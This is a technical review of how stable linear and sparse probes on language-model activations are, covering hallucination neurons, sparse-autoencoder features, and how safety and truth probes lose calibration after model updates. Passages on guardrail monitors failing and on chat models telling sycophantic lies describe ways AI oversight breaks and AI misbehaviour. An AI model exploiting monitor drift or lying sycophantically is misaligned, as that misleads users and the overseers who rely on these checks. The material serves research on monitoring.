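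Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the best total weight for them is 2. The weights $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ all give the same scores and the same L1 penalty, so an L1-penalised fit could return any of them. Of the three, $(1, 1)$ has the smallest L2 penalty.

Real neurons are rarely exact copies, and small accidents of the sample then decide. Take two standardised neurons that correlate at $\rho = 0.95$ with each other and at 0.5 with the label. The algebra is simplest for a linear regression that minimises half the mean squared error plus the L1 penalty. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the neurons' correlations with the label in the training sample, the probe keeps only neuron 1 when

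$$c_1 - c_2 \ge (1-\rho)(c_1 - \alpha) .$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the right side is about 0.005. In a sample of 200 examples, $c_1 - c_2$ varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The probe therefore keeps just one neuron about four times in five, and is equally likely to keep either one. The scores of two probes that keep different neurons still correlate at 0.95.

Zou and Hastie described this behaviour in 2005, in the paper that introduced the elastic net as a remedy.

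### Measuring the overlap between lists

Jaccard similarity divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. In the two-neuron example, two refits give identical lists 36% of the time. In another 32% of cases, one list has a single neuron and the other has both, and in the remaining 32% the lists have nothing in common. The average Jaccard similarity is therefore about 0.52, although the network never changed and the neurons are equally good.

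Jaccard similarity makes the overlap between two lists look smaller than it is. Two lists of ten neurons that share six have a Jaccard similarity of 6/14, or 0.43. Lists of different lengths can't reach 1. For a list of four and a list of ten, the maximum is 0.4.

Some overlap also happens by chance. Two random lists of $k$ neurons out of $d$ share $k^2/d$ neurons on average, which is 0.0003 for lists of 10 out of 348,160 and can be ignored. Chance overlap matters when the pool is small. Two random lists of 5 out of 15 have an average Jaccard similarity $J_0$ of 0.21. The usual correction is $(J - J_0)/(1 - J_0)$, which turns a measured 0.43 into 0.27.

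Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown proposed an index in 2018 that builds in this correction and handles many refits at once. For $M$ refits, let $\hat p_j$ be the share of refits that select neuron $j$, and $\bar k$ the average length of the list:

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)} .$$

The index is 1 if every refit gives the same list and averages 0 if the lists are random. With a large pool and many refits, it is close to $\sum_j \hat p_j^2 / \sum_j \hat p_j$, the chance that a neuron on one list is also on another. It is 0.60 for the two-neuron example.

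The selection frequencies $\hat p_j$ are informative by themselves, because a list with an average stability of 0.6 may contain some neurons that always return and others that almost never do. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection (2010) uses them directly. One draws many random halves of the data, fits the sparse probe to each, and keeps the neurons that at least a share $\pi$ of the fits select. If each fit selects $q$ neurons on average, the expected number of irrelevant neurons kept is at most

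$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,d} .$$

For $q = 10$, $\pi = 0.9$ and 348,160 candidates, the bound is about 0.0004. But it assumes that all irrelevant neurons are equally likely to be selected, and a near-copy of a relevant neuron is far more likely to be selected than other irrelevant neurons.

### The hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a very small set of "H-neurons" predicts and influences whether a language model makes things up. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with some changes on Gemma 3 4B and checked whether other neurons would also work.

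The model has 34 layers with 10,240 feedforward neurons each, or 348,160 candidates. The researchers took 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (questions from web searches). They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only questions with ten right answers or none. They computed each neuron's normalised contribution to its layer's output and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these values. The neurons with non-zero weights are the H-neurons.

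For TriviaQA, the tests of stability used a second run of the experiment, which selected ten neurons where the first had selected nine.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | AUROC | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Mean bootstrap Jaccard | Also at the top of an L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.820 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

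Detection works well on two of the three datasets, though leaving out questions with mixed answers makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 correlate above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. This would be expected if the penalty picks representatives from groups of correlated neurons. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so the partner may be a poor substitute. The study also doesn't report how many randomly chosen neurons have such a partner, and with 348,160 candidates it could be most of them. A more direct test would be to delete the selected neurons, refit the probe and measure how far the AUROC falls.

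**Bootstrap stability.** Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on five bootstrap samples and averaged the Jaccard similarity over all pairs. If the lists are about equally long, a similarity of 0.47 means that about 64% of the neurons on one list are also on another, and 0.69 means about 82%. Bootstrap samples share many examples, so separate datasets would probably agree less. With so few resamples, selection frequencies come only in steps of 20 percentage points, and the average for a list of four neurons depends heavily on one or two of them.

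**Agreement with an L2 probe.** The researchers refitted the probe with an L2 penalty, ranked all neurons by the size of their weights and took the same number of top neurons as the L1 probe had selected. The two sets overlapped by 0% to 25%. An L2 penalty spreads weight across a group of correlated neurons, so a neuron with many near-copies gets a low rank even if the group matters most. The low overlap is good evidence that neurons are correlated, but not that the L1 probe chose bad ones.

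Zeroing the nine neurons from the first TriviaQA run lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% on 500 held-out questions with five random seeds ($p < 0.001$). In a similar test on a medical version of the model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points ($p = 0.026$). Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a larger causal effect than random neurons from the same layers.

That conclusion is weaker than the p-values suggest. Accuracy on TriviaQA with random neurons suppressed is 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may occur with any nine neurons. The significance test compares suppression with no intervention, not with suppression of random neurons. The drop is also odd, because suppressing neurons that cause hallucination should raise accuracy, though the list includes neurons with weights of either sign, so some may support right answers. The paper mentions a stricter control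 for future work, suppressing neurons that correlate with the selected ones. If that had the same effect, the selected neurons would not be special.

**Other datasets.** The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists share four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists share one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists share none. The published p-value for the overlap of four is $2.4 \times 10^{-17}$, but it is this small mostly because it is calculated against random draws from all 348,160 neurons. If both lists were drawn from a common pool of 100 predictive neurons, the p-value would be about 0.003. An overlap of four would still be unlikely by chance, and three neurons also recur in the medical version of the model.

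The probes transfer between datasets better than the lists of selected neurons do. The NQ-Open probe ranks BioASQ answers with an AUROC of 0.809, although the two lists in the overlap test had no neuron in common, so different neurons seem to carry related signals. The probe's balanced accuracy on BioASQ (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) is only 0.540, which means that its threshold did not transfer along with the ranking.

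Cavus and colleagues set their own limits for concern, which they call empirical guidelines: more than 30% of neurons with a close partner, a Jaccard similarity below 0.7, or an overlap with the L2 ranking below 50%. BioASQ misses the Jaccard limit by 0.01, a gap too small to matter with five resamples. But the study does support its main point that a probe can detect hallucination well without having found the neurons responsible for it.

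### When the features change too

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_j z_j(h)\, d_j .$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_j(h)$ is its activation, which is zero for most inputs. In the common TopK version, only the $k$ largest $z_j$ stay above zero. A sparse probe can use these features instead of neurons, in the hope that each has a clearer meaning. But unlike the loss of a penalised logistic regression, an autoencoder's training loss has many local minima, so a new random seed can produce a different dictionary.

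Features have no fixed order, so one has to match the features of two dictionaries before comparing which ones were selected. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions $d_j$ and once using the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

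By this rule, two autoencoders with 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, although they were trained on the same data in the same order. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in a second autoencoder responds to fragments of words.

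Small dictionaries are much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. Across five seeds, 93.3% of features had a match, with a mean cosine of 0.886. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 42% and 30%, because Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence, which removes much of the detail that a large dictionary would pick up. But Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger dictionaries when they changed only the size.

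Stability also depends on $k$, the number of active features. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds when they raised $k$. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They argue that a dictionary recovers the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, varying the dictionary's size and the texts it was trained on. Consistent with their theory, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. Between dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features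 matched. If they are right, a probe for a common property could use a small, stable dictionary, while a probe for a rare one would depend on the part of a large dictionary that changes most.

#### Are the useful features the stable ones?

An unstable dictionary does less harm if the features that matter reappear across runs, and two studies seem to disagree about whether they do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and its own seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones) and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction much less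 than removing a quarter as many stable features.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite for the most important features, those whose removal does the most damage. In five models, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 matched across seeds, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary. This happens because the activations vary enormously along a single direction, which each autoencoder divides up differently. Without that direction in the input, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 matched.

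Both results can be true, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable and unstable features, and 50 features out of 16,384 may hardly affect an average over random samples. For a probe, the practical advice is to look for an oversized direction and remove it before training the autoencoder.

Good probe accuracy is no evidence that the features are reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. They tested probes that read a single feature, and the accuracy of these probes was about the same with small and large amounts of data. Yet few of the features matched those of the largest version:

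| Type of autoencoder | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 16,384 features | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU, 65,536 features | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Matches below the 0.7 cut-off can be meaningless. In one pair with an average cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, the feature from the small run responds to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code, although the encoder and decoder pairings agree. These runs differ in the amount of data, and their seeds were not deliberately varied. In two of the three example pairs, the features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the autoencoders started from the same random weights. New seeds might well lower the agreement further.

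For a sparse probe on autoencoder features, the two kinds of instability multiply. Suppose 42% of features return in a new dictionary, and a refitted probe selects 64% of those available again, as on TriviaQA. Only about 27% of the original list would then come back. (This assumes that the selected features are as reproducible as the average one.)

### Remedies

**Grouping correlated neurons** addresses the cause of the problem. One clusters the neurons, averages the activations in each cluster and fits the sparse probe to the averages. In the two-neuron example, the pair becomes a single candidate. The result is a claim about groups, which is all that the data support. The cluster boundaries are hard to choose. If neuron A correlates at 0.7 with B, and B at 0.7 with C, A and C may be uncorrelated, so a cut-off of 0.7 can put unrelated neurons in the same cluster. If both correlations are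 at least 0.9, A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more. The clusters should also come from data other than the examples used to test their stability.

**An elastic net** adds an L2 penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$, to the L1 penalty. In the example, the probe then drops neuron 2 only if

$$c_1 - c_2 \ge (c_1 - \alpha)\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{1+\lambda}\right) .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the required gap rises from 0.005 to about 0.05, well above the typical chance difference of 0.02. The probe keeps both neurons in about nine refits out of ten, compared with one in five before. The elastic net doesn't require clustering, but it produces a longer list and has two penalties to tune. The extra shrinkage also makes the probabilities less extreme, so the probe needs recalibrating. The elastic net seems the best default for someone who wants a list of neurons.

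Selection frequencies let readers see which neurons on the list to take seriously, though they don't make the probe more stable. For a neuron with a true frequency of 0.6, the standard error of the estimate is 0.22 with five resamples and 0.05 with 100. Once the activations are stored, the additional fits take little compute compared with generating ten answers to thousands of questions. However, correlated neurons can all have low frequencies because the probe selects them interchangeably. If each refit selects one of ten near-copies, and each is selected equally often, each has a frequency of 0.1 and none passes the threshold. It is therefore better to count how often a refit selects any member of a correlated group.

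The same idea works for dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed duplicates and started a new autoencoder from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Further training made some of the features less reproducible again, so one should measure stability at the end. Predicting stability takes less compute than measuring it. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six statistics from a single training run predicted which features were stable, with an AUROC of 0.869.

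**Claiming only a subspace** means saying that the signal lies somewhere in the span of certain directions, without attributing it to any particular one. Cavus and colleagues settle on this interpretation of the H-neurons. Gerasimov and colleagues have evidence for it in autoencoders, where the unstable features from different runs span nearly the same space even though the individual features differ. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) point out in *Invariant Atoms* that infinitely many sets of directions span the same subspace, so such a claim can't single out one set.

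The claim can also be too easy to satisfy. The unstable features in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the activation space. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of any vector. A subspace is informative only if it is small and its overlap between runs is well above that of random subspaces of the same size.

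## Retraining the network underneath

After a network is fine-tuned, a probe trained on the old version often still ranks cases well, but its threshold and probabilities may no longer be accurate. The old probe's weights don't apply to a network trained from a new random start, because the two networks use different coordinates.

### Why a new random start changes the coordinates

Suppose one part of a network produces a vector $h = W_1 x$ and the next part computes $W_2 h$. Take any rotation $Q$, and replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^\top$. The hidden vector is now $Qh$, but the next part computes

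$$W_2 Q^\top Q h = W_2 h ,$$

so the network's output is the same for every input. A probe with weights $w$ needs the weights $Qw$ in the rotated network, because $(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w\cdot h$. With two units and a quarter turn, $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. The two probes give identical scores, yet their weight vectors have a cosine of 0. With 4,096 units and a random rotation, the cosine would rarely be further than 0.05 from zero.

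In a language model, this freedom applies to the vector that each layer passes on, because the rest of the network reads and writes it through matrices, though the normalisation steps in between complicate this slightly. Feedforward neurons have less freedom, because each one passes through its own nonlinear function and a general rotation would change the output. Reordering them along with their incoming and outgoing weights still leaves the output unchanged, so neuron 4,146 of layer 16 in one network has no special relation to the neuron in the same position in another.

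Common optimisers scale the step for each weight separately, which favours some coordinates over others, so real networks are not exactly random rotations of one another. But even reordering the coordinates makes a comparison of raw weights meaningless.

Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and usually changes them only a little. Rotating the hidden vector doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along such a rotation. A fine-tuned network therefore keeps roughly the same coordinates as the original, so comparing weights makes sense.

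### Thirty personas and a truth probe

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 30 characters, such as Darwin, on 300 answers in that character's voice. At layer 30, the truth probes refitted after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe.

All these probes use the same training statements, which raises the cosine similarity between their directions, as it does whenever probes are refit on shared data. The cosine of 0.97 is good evidence that fine-tuning barely changed how the network represents those statements, but not that the direction is well estimated.

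The cosine also depends on the layer and on the kind of fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning | Model and layer | Cosine with original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Persona answers | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 30 | 0.97 |
| Persona answers | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.82 |
| Open Character Training | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.40 |
| Emergent misalignment | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.58 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen 3 8B, layer 24 | 0.49 |
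| Emergent misalignment | Qwen 2.5 14B, layer 32 | 0.35 |

Open Character Training is a heavier method that trains a character into the model from a written description of its voice and worldview. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad data, here harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The paper contrasts the 0.97 for personas with the 0.58 for emergent misalignment, but those figures come from different layers. At layer 56 the figures are 0.82 and 0.58, a much smaller gap.

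### How the direction can survive while calibration does not

A cosine ignores the intercept and the length of the weights, and calibration depends on both. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation. The old probe's score becomes

$$w\cdot(h+\delta) + b = s(h) + w\cdot\delta .$$

If fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, every probe score moves by $w\cdot\delta$, so the AUROC doesn't change. The class-mean difference and the covariance don't change either, so a refitted probe has the same direction as before and only needs a new intercept, $b - w\cdot\delta$. If fine-tuning instead halved every activation, the best direction would still be the same, but the old probe's scores, excluding the intercept, would be half as large as before.

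The persona study's tables do show the level of the scores moving. Averaged over 30 personas and 14,400 statements, the log-odds at layer 30 were:

| Activations from | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | −1.32 |
| Persona model | −1.24 | −1.61 |

Reusing the original probe on a persona model lowers the average score by 0.35. A uniform shift of that size multiplies the odds by 0.70, which lowers a predicted probability of 0.50 to 0.41 even though the truth of the statements hasn't changed.

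Refitting moved the average further away, to −1.61, but it would have brought the average back to −0.89 if fine-tuning had only added a constant vector. One plausible reason is that the researchers fitted the probes on plain text but scored statements in a chat format, and fine-tuning may shift the two differently. They also mention that on Llama, at layers 24 to 30, the plain-text probe does no better than chance at separating true from false statements in chat format. So the table shows that score levels can move while the direction stays the same, but it doesn't measure how much calibration a working probe loses.

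A check at layer 56, where the probe does work in chat format, is more informative. The researchers scaled scores so that the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. They measured how much more a character's outdated beliefs (that light travels through an aether, for instance) rose on this scale than other falsehoods on similar topics. After Open Character Training, the difference was 0.39 when they kept the probe's old direction but remeasured the 0 and 1 points on the new model. With the old scale, it was only 0.04, which would have suggested that almost nothing had happened. A constant shift in scores cancels out of this comparison, so the spacing between true and false statements along the old direction must have shrunk.

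### Reusing a probe after an update

The angle a direction has turned doesn't reliably show whether a probe still works. Tsatsos found that the class-mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors, but the reused probes' AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053. Based on the turn alone, probes on the distilled models (trained on a stronger model's reasoning) would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the turn was probably into directions along which prompts barely vary, which the covariance-weighted cosine would discount. Directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts under distillation. An angle of 35 degrees is a cosine of 0.82, so the persona models' cosine of 0.82 at layer 56 isn't a cause for concern by itself.

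Duan (2026) reports a much less reassuring result in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan trained probes for four properties on two models, froze them and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning with small add-on weight matrices did so in 43% to 54%. Probes refitted on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still there but along a different direction.

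The size of the drop depended heavily on the property being probed. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the probes for personal information and for 8% of the probes that distinguish unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Duan also included six layers of each model regardless of which worked best, so his percentages don't predict what a developer who has picked a good layer would see.

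Token position may explain more of the disagreement. Duan's probes read the last token of a chat prompt, where the model is about to answer, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared these two kinds of position using probes for a text's authorship, and measured performance by $d'$, the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. On the tokens of the text itself, moving probes between base and post-trained models lowered $d'$ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position, even probes trained on the post-trained model itself did worse than probes trained on the base model in four of six model families, by up to 0.90. For normally distributed scores with a $d'$ of 2, a loss of 0.15 lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90, and a loss of 0.90 lowers it to 0.78.

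### A stable AUROC and a broken threshold

Updating a model may change a probe's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold even when the probe still ranks prompts about as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts and then replaced the model with a publicly released update. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

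A modest shift in the scores is enough to raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 15.12%. If benign scores are normally distributed, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average before the shift and 1.03 above it afterward. Raising every benign score by 1.3 standard deviations would have this effect, and if the harmful prompts' scores rose by the same amount, the AUROC wouldn't change. In the actual updates, the spread of the scores changed too, and Shire and Kim needed both the new average and the new standard deviation to account for the false-positive rates.

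(Eight of the ten increases came from the nine tests in their initial phase. The later tests used other kinds of update and another input format, so the difference could come from either.)

Shire and Kim applied an AUROC-based rule, built from Duan's criteria, across layers. It flagged only 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A second rule, which estimates the new rate from the average and standard deviation of scores on stored benign prompts, flagged 92% of those cases and correctly cleared 90% of the others. This second rule needs no labelled harmful prompts.

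The gap between ranking and thresholds also explains why the two studies differ about repairs. One repair is to run unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan found that this repaired all 111 damaged probes he tried it on, without recalibration. But according to Shire and Kim, he counted a probe as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. In their own tests, mapped probes kept their AUROC, but with one type of map, the false-positive rate at the old threshold was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, this happened in 13 of 27. Mapping the activations is therefore a good way to recover a probe's direction, but its threshold still has to be reset.

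### When the property itself moves

Further training can make some lies harder for a probe to detect, even if a developer refits the probe after every update. Ying and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions, which are trained further to follow instructions and please users. Within each model, they trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base version to 0.62 in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

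This experiment never applies a probe from one network to another, so a change of coordinates can't explain the fall. The relation between two kinds of falsehood within a single network changed. A refitted truth probe could match the old one on factual statements but catch fewer sycophantic lies.

The result depends somewhat on how the probes were fitted. On two Qwen models, the fall appears only with an L2 penalty 10,000 times as strong as the one in the paper's main experiments, and the detailed Llama results also use that stronger penalty. A strong penalty tilts the weights towards the class-mean difference, so part of the fall may reflect changes in that direction rather than in all the information a probe could use. Sycophantic lies were also hard to detect this way in the base models.

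In the one small comparison of neuron lists, Cavus and colleagues selected nine hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B and seven in MedGemma, its medical version. Three neurons were on both lists, a Jaccard similarity of 0.23. MedGemma derives from Gemma 3, so it makes sense to match neurons by number. But the Gemma list came from trivia questions and the MedGemma list from biomedical ones. Making the same change of dataset within Gemma alone gave a similarity of 0.29, which is hardly different for lists this short. The change of model may have had very little effect on which neurons were selected, but testing that would require lists from the same questions on both models.

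### Comparing networks with different random starts

The easiest way to compare probes fitted to two networks is to run both on the same new inputs and correlate their scores, because the scores don't depend on either network's activation coordinates. This works well for a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. Probes that predict whether a network's answer is correct may have a low correlation even when both are accurate, because the two networks get different questions right.

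Noise in the fitting also lowers the correlation. The textbook correction, due to Spearman, divides by how well each probe agrees with its own refits:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}} .$$

If the probes for networks A and B correlate at 0.60, and refits on separate data correlate at 0.80 within A and 0.75 within B, the corrected correlation is 0.60/√(0.80 × 0.75), or about 0.77. Li and Ni (2026) show in *Measured or Real?* that this correction can fail badly when the refits hardly agree. They correlated two measures of how difficult training images are, each averaged over two training seeds, within each of 100 image classes. The corrected correlations exceeded 1 in absolute value for 70 classes, because the correction divided by numbers close to zero. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using the upper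 ends of their confidence intervals in the division. When a probe's refits barely agree, it is better to report the raw correlation and improve the probe.

Rotating the activations doesn't change the distances between them, since $\lVert Qh_1 - Qh_2\rVert = \lVert h_1 - h_2\rVert$. We can therefore use these distances to check whether two networks arrange the same inputs in a similar way. But we can learn little about any one probe from them, because a probe may rely on directions that contribute almost nothing to the distances.

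Weights become comparable after alignment. With centred activations from both networks on the same inputs as the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$, orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that minimises

$$\lVert X_A Q^\top - X_B \rVert^2 .$$

One can then compare $Qw_A$ with $w_B$. Li and Ni tested the alignment step on three copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, trained from different seeds. Before alignment, the average correlation between same-numbered features in different copies was 0.003. After they fitted an alignment on half the test images, the average on the other half was 0.813. Distances between images, which need no alignment, had a correlation of 0.823 between copies.

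The separate half matters because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, and each input supplies only 4,096 numbers to fit them. With fewer than about 2,000 inputs, the alignment could match the two networks far better on those inputs than on new ones.

These figures are for image features, not for probes or language models, but the models needed for a direct test exist. The MultiBERTs, released in 2021, are 25 BERT language models trained from different seeds, and the PolyPythias suite (2025) adds nine seeds for each of five small Pythia models. Fitting a probe for the same property to each model, then comparing the probes' aligned weights with their scores, would show how much of a probe's direction depends on the property and how much on the training run.

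Alignment can even let a probe transfer between unrelated model families. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps activations from several language models into one shared space. Probes for nine properties, trained in that space on four models, reached an average AUROC of 0.959 on a fifth, OLMo, without refitting. AUROC measures ranking, and the experience with model updates is a good reason to recheck the probabilities and thresholds before trusting them.

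### What to recheck after an update

If the new model was trained from a new random initialization, its developer should first refit the probe or align the activations. After fine-tuning or a routine release, the developer can run the following checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

1. **Score stored benign prompts again.** This takes one pass through the new model and no new labels. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten should score above the threshold, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points on the rate. The average and standard deviation of all the scores show a shift more precisely than ten cases can.

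2. **Set the threshold again on the same prompts.** In the nine tests of Shire and Kim's initial phase, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. It works only if the stored prompts resemble current traffic, and it leaves the share of positives caught unknown.

3. **Score stored labelled cases.** For a property of the input, the old labels are still valid, so AUROC, the catch rate at the new threshold and the calibration slope and intercept need no new labelling. Duan's probes for high-stakes requests show why the catch rate belongs on this list. Their median loss of AUROC was only 0.014, but the median catch rate at 1% false positives fell by almost 12 percentage points.

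4. **Label the new model's own behaviour.** A correctness or deception probe needs this before step 3 makes sense. Someone has to generate the updated model's answers and grade them, which usually costs far more than running the probe. A few hundred graded answers are enough for Platt scaling.

5. **Realign or refit if the ranking has worsened.** Realignment needs the old model or its stored activations, but no labels. Refitting needs labelled cases and the new model's activations on them. Either way, the threshold and the calibration need setting again on cases not used for the repair.

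6. **Test neighbouring kinds of case.** For a truth probe these would include sycophantic lies. They take the most work to collect, and they matter most after post-training that changes how a model treats its users, since a probe can pass every check on its original kind of data and still have lost them.

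## Experiments with a known answer: probes that read the wrong property

A probe can be calibrated and stable while detecting a property other than the intended one, if that property correlates with the labels. The clearest evidence comes from experiments where researchers set up the data or the network so that they know in advance what a probe could have learned.

### Memorised words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that tag each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Such a probe might use grammatical information in the activations, or it might just learn which tag each word usually takes. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of 45 tags and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence.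 These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with nearly 40,000 sentences:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
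| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one, so its small gain could easily come from memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), probably because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

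Testing calibration on held-out sentences would not expose this kind of memorisation. The 92.8% accuracy was measured on held-out sentences, and the probe can reach it because they repeat words from the training sentences. For the random tags, a lookup table would be almost perfectly calibrated if it returned the memorised tag for every known word and the overall tag frequencies for every new one. Probes refitted on other sentences would also agree with one another, since common words occur in every sample.

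Held-out calibration catches a probe that memorises single training cases, like the correctness probe that can fit any labels on 2,000 questions, but it can miss memorisation if the same items recur in the test set. For a word-level probe, the remedy is to keep some words out of training altogether. For a correctness probe, one can keep out whole topics, or every question about certain people and places. A control task is harder to build for a correctness probe. Belinkov notes that the idea doesn't carry over clearly from words to whole sentences, and if each question occurs only once, nothing can predict its random label at test time.

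### Two objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity penalises capable probes. Memorising words is part of knowing a language, they argue, so there is no reason to prefer a probe that is bad at it. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a label $T$ and an activation $R$, which is how much knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

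$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R) .$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's expected log loss. No probe can have an expected log loss below $H(T\mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound.

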